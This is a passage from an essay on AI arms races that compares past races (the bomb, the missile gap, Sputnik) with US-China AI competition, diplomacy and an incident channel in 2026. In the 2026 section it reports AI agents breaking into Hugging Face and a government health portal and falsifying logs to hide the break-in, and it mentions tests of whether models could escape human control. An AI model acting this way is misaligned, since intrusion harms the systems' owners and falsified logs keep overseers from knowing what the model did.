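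Better information didn't end the race either. In the race models, a leader who learns that its rival is far behind can slow down without much risk of losing. German officials decided against a full-scale bomb effort in 1942, and Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he knew Germany was no longer a threat, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

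### The missile gap

American officials in the late 1950s worried about a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Khrushchev later admitted that he had been bluffing. When Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

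Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have raced if both sides' missile numbers had been public. The dates support this only in part. The false estimate helps explain the first 40 missiles, but the United States increased its force from 40 to more than 1,000 by 1965, after it had discovered the mistake. President Kennedy had campaigned on closing the gap, and by then the air force and its suppliers had programmes to protect. The Soviet Union responded by building more missiles, and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

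Accurate information eventually helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit their arms race. Satellites disproved the missile gap in 1961 and later let each country count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. The two countries relied on this when they agreed to freeze the number of launchers in 1972.

Correct information about a close rival can start a race just as quickly. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. The comparison is loose, since South Africa's neighbours were far less able to compete than the superpowers.

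Companies that try to impress investors by exaggerating what their AI can do are taking a risk similar to the one Khrushchev took when he exaggerated Soviet missile strength. A foreign government can't tell which claims are advertising and may decide it is safer to believe them all.

### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, where the game was invented. Two months later, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan a year. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

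Google's AlphaGo was only one of the reasons for China's plan. China had already announced an AI programme in May 2016, and the White House published its own AI strategy that October, which Chinese officials could read. The plan also called for laws, ethical rules and ways of assessing AI's safety by 2025, but American politicians mostly noticed its goal of leading the world. Congress set up a commission on AI and national security in 2018, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

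American attention turned to China's AI progress in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, and members of Congress proposed wider bans.

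Amodei argued that week that DeepSeek's work was roughly on trend. He said AI had been getting cheaper every year, and that DeepSeek's previous model, which had caused much less excitement, was about what he would have expected. If he was right, a steady trend surprised investors and politicians as much as a jump would have. He concluded that the United States should tighten its restrictions on chips.

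The Trump administration already opposed AI rules when the market reacted to DeepSeek's R1, and Trump had revoked Biden's order a week earlier. R1 gave opponents of regulation a new argument, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". But the government didn't compete consistently. It restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and later permitted sales of a more powerful chip.

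In all four cases, attention to what a rival had done or might do increased competition, but famous cases are poor evidence of how often this happens. The biologists at Asilomar paused some of their experiments even though they worked in competing laboratories. However, none of them expected to rule the world by finishing first, and they had noticed a danger in their own work rather than a rival's advance.

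### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese leaders noticed AI's dangers at about the same time in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, about a month after Mythos Preview came out, South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI because its rapid progress had made both more worried about misuse. By the time Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, had falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia had also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

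At the September summit, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

Neither the US nor China agreed to slow down AI development. A few weeks earlier, Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, so that they would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before the summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement that AI must always stay under human control.

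The American offer of talks made some people more competitive. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators saw it as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. In October, Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wrote that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was even advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that its developers might need to speed up.

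The next round took place in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.

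Chinese companies did more than the summits required. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of them. Tencent then published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of extreme risks, and DeepSeek paid an outside group to check whether one of its models could escape human control. Moonshot went further and reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company can publish a report without falling behind its rivals, but Moonshot gave up a capability that customers might have paid for. The Chinese government's latest AI safety framework, published in September, also explicitly mentions loss of control.

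### Whether shared attention helps

Attention to the trend may help governments cooperate, because two governments can't agree to limit a danger until both have noticed it. The Trump administration and China had no official dialogue on AI until both had become alarmed, and each step followed new evidence of what AI could do. The race models leave out this benefit because their teams can't make agreements. Kokotajlo now favors much more openness. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed a plan called "AI 2040", in which the United States and China would be extremely transparent about their AI research to prevent a race. Each country would need this information to check that the other was keeping an agreement, even though full information can increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

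The pessimistic view is that governments mostly respond to the trend by trying to win. A country can start racing on its own, but it needs its rival's cooperation to stop safely, so competition tends to come first. The United States responded to Sputnik in four months but took more than a decade to agree on missile limits. China published its AI plan 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The AI incident channel came quickly by comparison, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it doesn't restrict anything either country wants to build.

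The size of the gap in AI between the United States and China makes agreement harder. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race models, that kind of gap leads to the most corner-cutting when both sides know about it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a possible bargain in which the weaker country gives up one dangerous technology and the stronger one shares other discoveries. It finds that such a bargain can prevent a race when the rewards of leading are high, but only if the gap is neither very small nor very large. Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's lead, which would rule out much of what the United States could offer.

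What leaders notice probably matters more than how early they notice it. They have a reason to hurry if they learn that a rival is catching up, and a reason to be careful if they learn that AI systems have escaped from their own companies' tests. A single announcement can give both reasons. The White House learned from Mythos Preview that AI could be dangerous, and Chinese companies learned how far behind they were.

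An incident channel could let governments warn each other about accidents without revealing everything their best models can do. This will be hard, because a report that an AI agent broke into a hospital's network also reveals how good the agent is at hacking. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. He also said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were bad enough to pass on.
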